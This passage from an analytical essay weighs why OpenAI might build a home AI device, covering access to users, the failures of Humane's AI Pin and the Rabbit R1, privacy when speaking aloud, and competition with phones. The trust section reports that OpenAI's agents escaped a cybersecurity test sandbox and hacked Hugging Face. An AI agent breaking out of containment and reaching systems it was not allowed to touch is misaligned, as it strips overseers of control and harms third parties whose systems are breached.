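Fadell is an outsider, and Fortune printed no response from OpenAI, but his explanation fits what Altman has said better than Brockman's does. It explains why OpenAI would make a device, but not yet why anyone would buy one. Someone who likes the iPhone's privacy rules is unlikely to want a device designed to get around them. OpenAI could reply that its customers would choose to share the data in return for better help.

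### Control over access to users

Other writers put more weight on OpenAI's dependence on its rivals. *OpenAI's Ambitions Just Became Crystal Clear*, a magazine essay, argues that Altman wants to "cut out the middleman". A device that held a customer's whole digital life would also be hard to leave, just as a family with iPhones, MacBooks and shared iCloud storage would struggle to switch to Android.

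In the Stratechery interview, the interviewer asked Brockman whether OpenAI had to sell directly to users to keep its models from becoming interchangeable. Brockman didn't accept this motive and replied that OpenAI's aim was for people to do more with AI. But he made a similar argument about chips. He said OpenAI had told chip companies what it needed for years, but they listened only some of the time. He called designing its own chip, Jalapeño, "very freeing". Apple and Google have even less reason to take OpenAI's advice about phones.

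Depending on other companies' devices has not held ChatGPT back so far; it has about a billion weekly users. OpenAI must be worried that Apple and Google could eventually give their own assistants privileges that ChatGPT lacks. Users may also leave by choice. In an Android Authority poll of 531 readers, printed with Horne's article, 66 per cent said they had left ChatGPT, most of them for another assistant. People who choose to answer a technology site's poll are not typical, but the result suggests that users can change chatbots easily.

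A device gives OpenAI control only if people keep using it. Others have found that part hard.

### Humane and Rabbit

Humane began selling its AI Pin in 2024 for $699, plus $24 a month. The wearer spoke to it or tapped it, and it answered aloud or projected text onto their palm with a laser. Humane meant it to spare people from looking at a phone, which is close to what Ive and Altman want. The pin failed commercially, and when HP bought most of the company in February 2025, Humane shut down the service and nearly all of the pins' features stopped working.

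The Rabbit R1, also from 2024, was a small orange box with a screen and a scroll wheel. It needed no subscription, and Rabbit promised it would operate apps for its owner. Enthusiasts soon got its software running on an ordinary Android phone, which made the box hard to justify.

OpenAI has answers to much of this. Both startups depended on other companies' models, and the models of 2024 were far weaker than today's. OpenAI makes its own models, has far more money than either startup had, and can advertise to everyone who opens ChatGPT.

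Better models don't remove the R1's main problem, however, because they also run on phones. Rabbit was an unknown company, and curiosity was enough to bring it 100,000 preorders, but it ended up with only 5,000 active users. A device by Ive and OpenAI will attract far more curiosity, so large first-month sales would be weak evidence that people will still be using it six months later.

### Speaking aloud near other people

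Even enthusiasts feel self-conscious about talking to a computer. Menlo told Forlini that its investors "feel a bit awkward" dictating in their open-plan office. Wispr lets people whisper instead, which Forlini thought might be even weirder. Stern's video has a short chapter on masks and beaks that people can wear to talk to AI without being overheard, but these seem unlikely to catch on.

One reason to start with a home speaker may be that people won't have to talk to it in an office. But others at home may overhear, and some of what users ask ChatGPT is private. Brockman told Stratechery that 300 million people a week ask it about health. Many of them would not want to describe a rash or a low mood aloud, or hear the answer read out, with a flatmate nearby. They can type the question privately on a phone.

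Voice has advantages when someone's hands or eyes are busy, as in cooking or driving, and for people who find typing difficult. But these cases are far from the "vast majority" of tasks.

### Doubts about trust

Stern's own doubts were mainly about trust. She spends more than six minutes of her video on OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the public backlash against AI and a private mode for ChatGPT, about four times as long as she spends on the devices. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After that, a customer might reasonably hesitate to put a camera made by OpenAI in their bedroom, since the company had lost control of its own software.

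In his most concrete reply, Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its systems and had used its newest model to look for weaknesses in them. He also said there had been a sandbox, a closed environment for the test, but the interviewer objected that nobody had checked it properly.

These measures could make it harder for outsiders to steal a customer's recordings, but they don't limit what OpenAI may do with them. According to Video Highlight's automatically generated summary, Brockman told Stern that the company was investing in systems that would let people verify how it handles their data. If OpenAI builds these systems into its devices, they would be a better answer than Altman's remark that people come to trust such a device over time.

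### The phone people already own

Any new device also has to compete with the phone its owner already carries, which can show a map, take a payment and run ChatGPT. Supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo argues that only a phone captures its owner's full situation from moment to moment, including their location, activity and messages, according to 极客公园. If Fadell is right that OpenAI wants context, a nightstand speaker is a poor way to get it, and OpenAI would do better to make a phone.

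Richard Ho, an OpenAI hardware executive, has made the best argument for a new device. He said in a talk at Stanford that phones don't suit AI agents because people use phones in sessions, opening an app, doing one thing and closing it. An agent that works in the background all day doesn't fit that pattern. A speaker would suit such an agent better because people don't have to open anything to use it.

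Ordinary smart speakers have had that advantage for about a decade, but 极客公园 points out that most ended up being used for alarms and weather reports. It blames their lack of cameras, which left them unable to detect what was happening in a room until somebody spoke. A camera could make OpenAI's speaker more useful, but only to people willing to be on camera.
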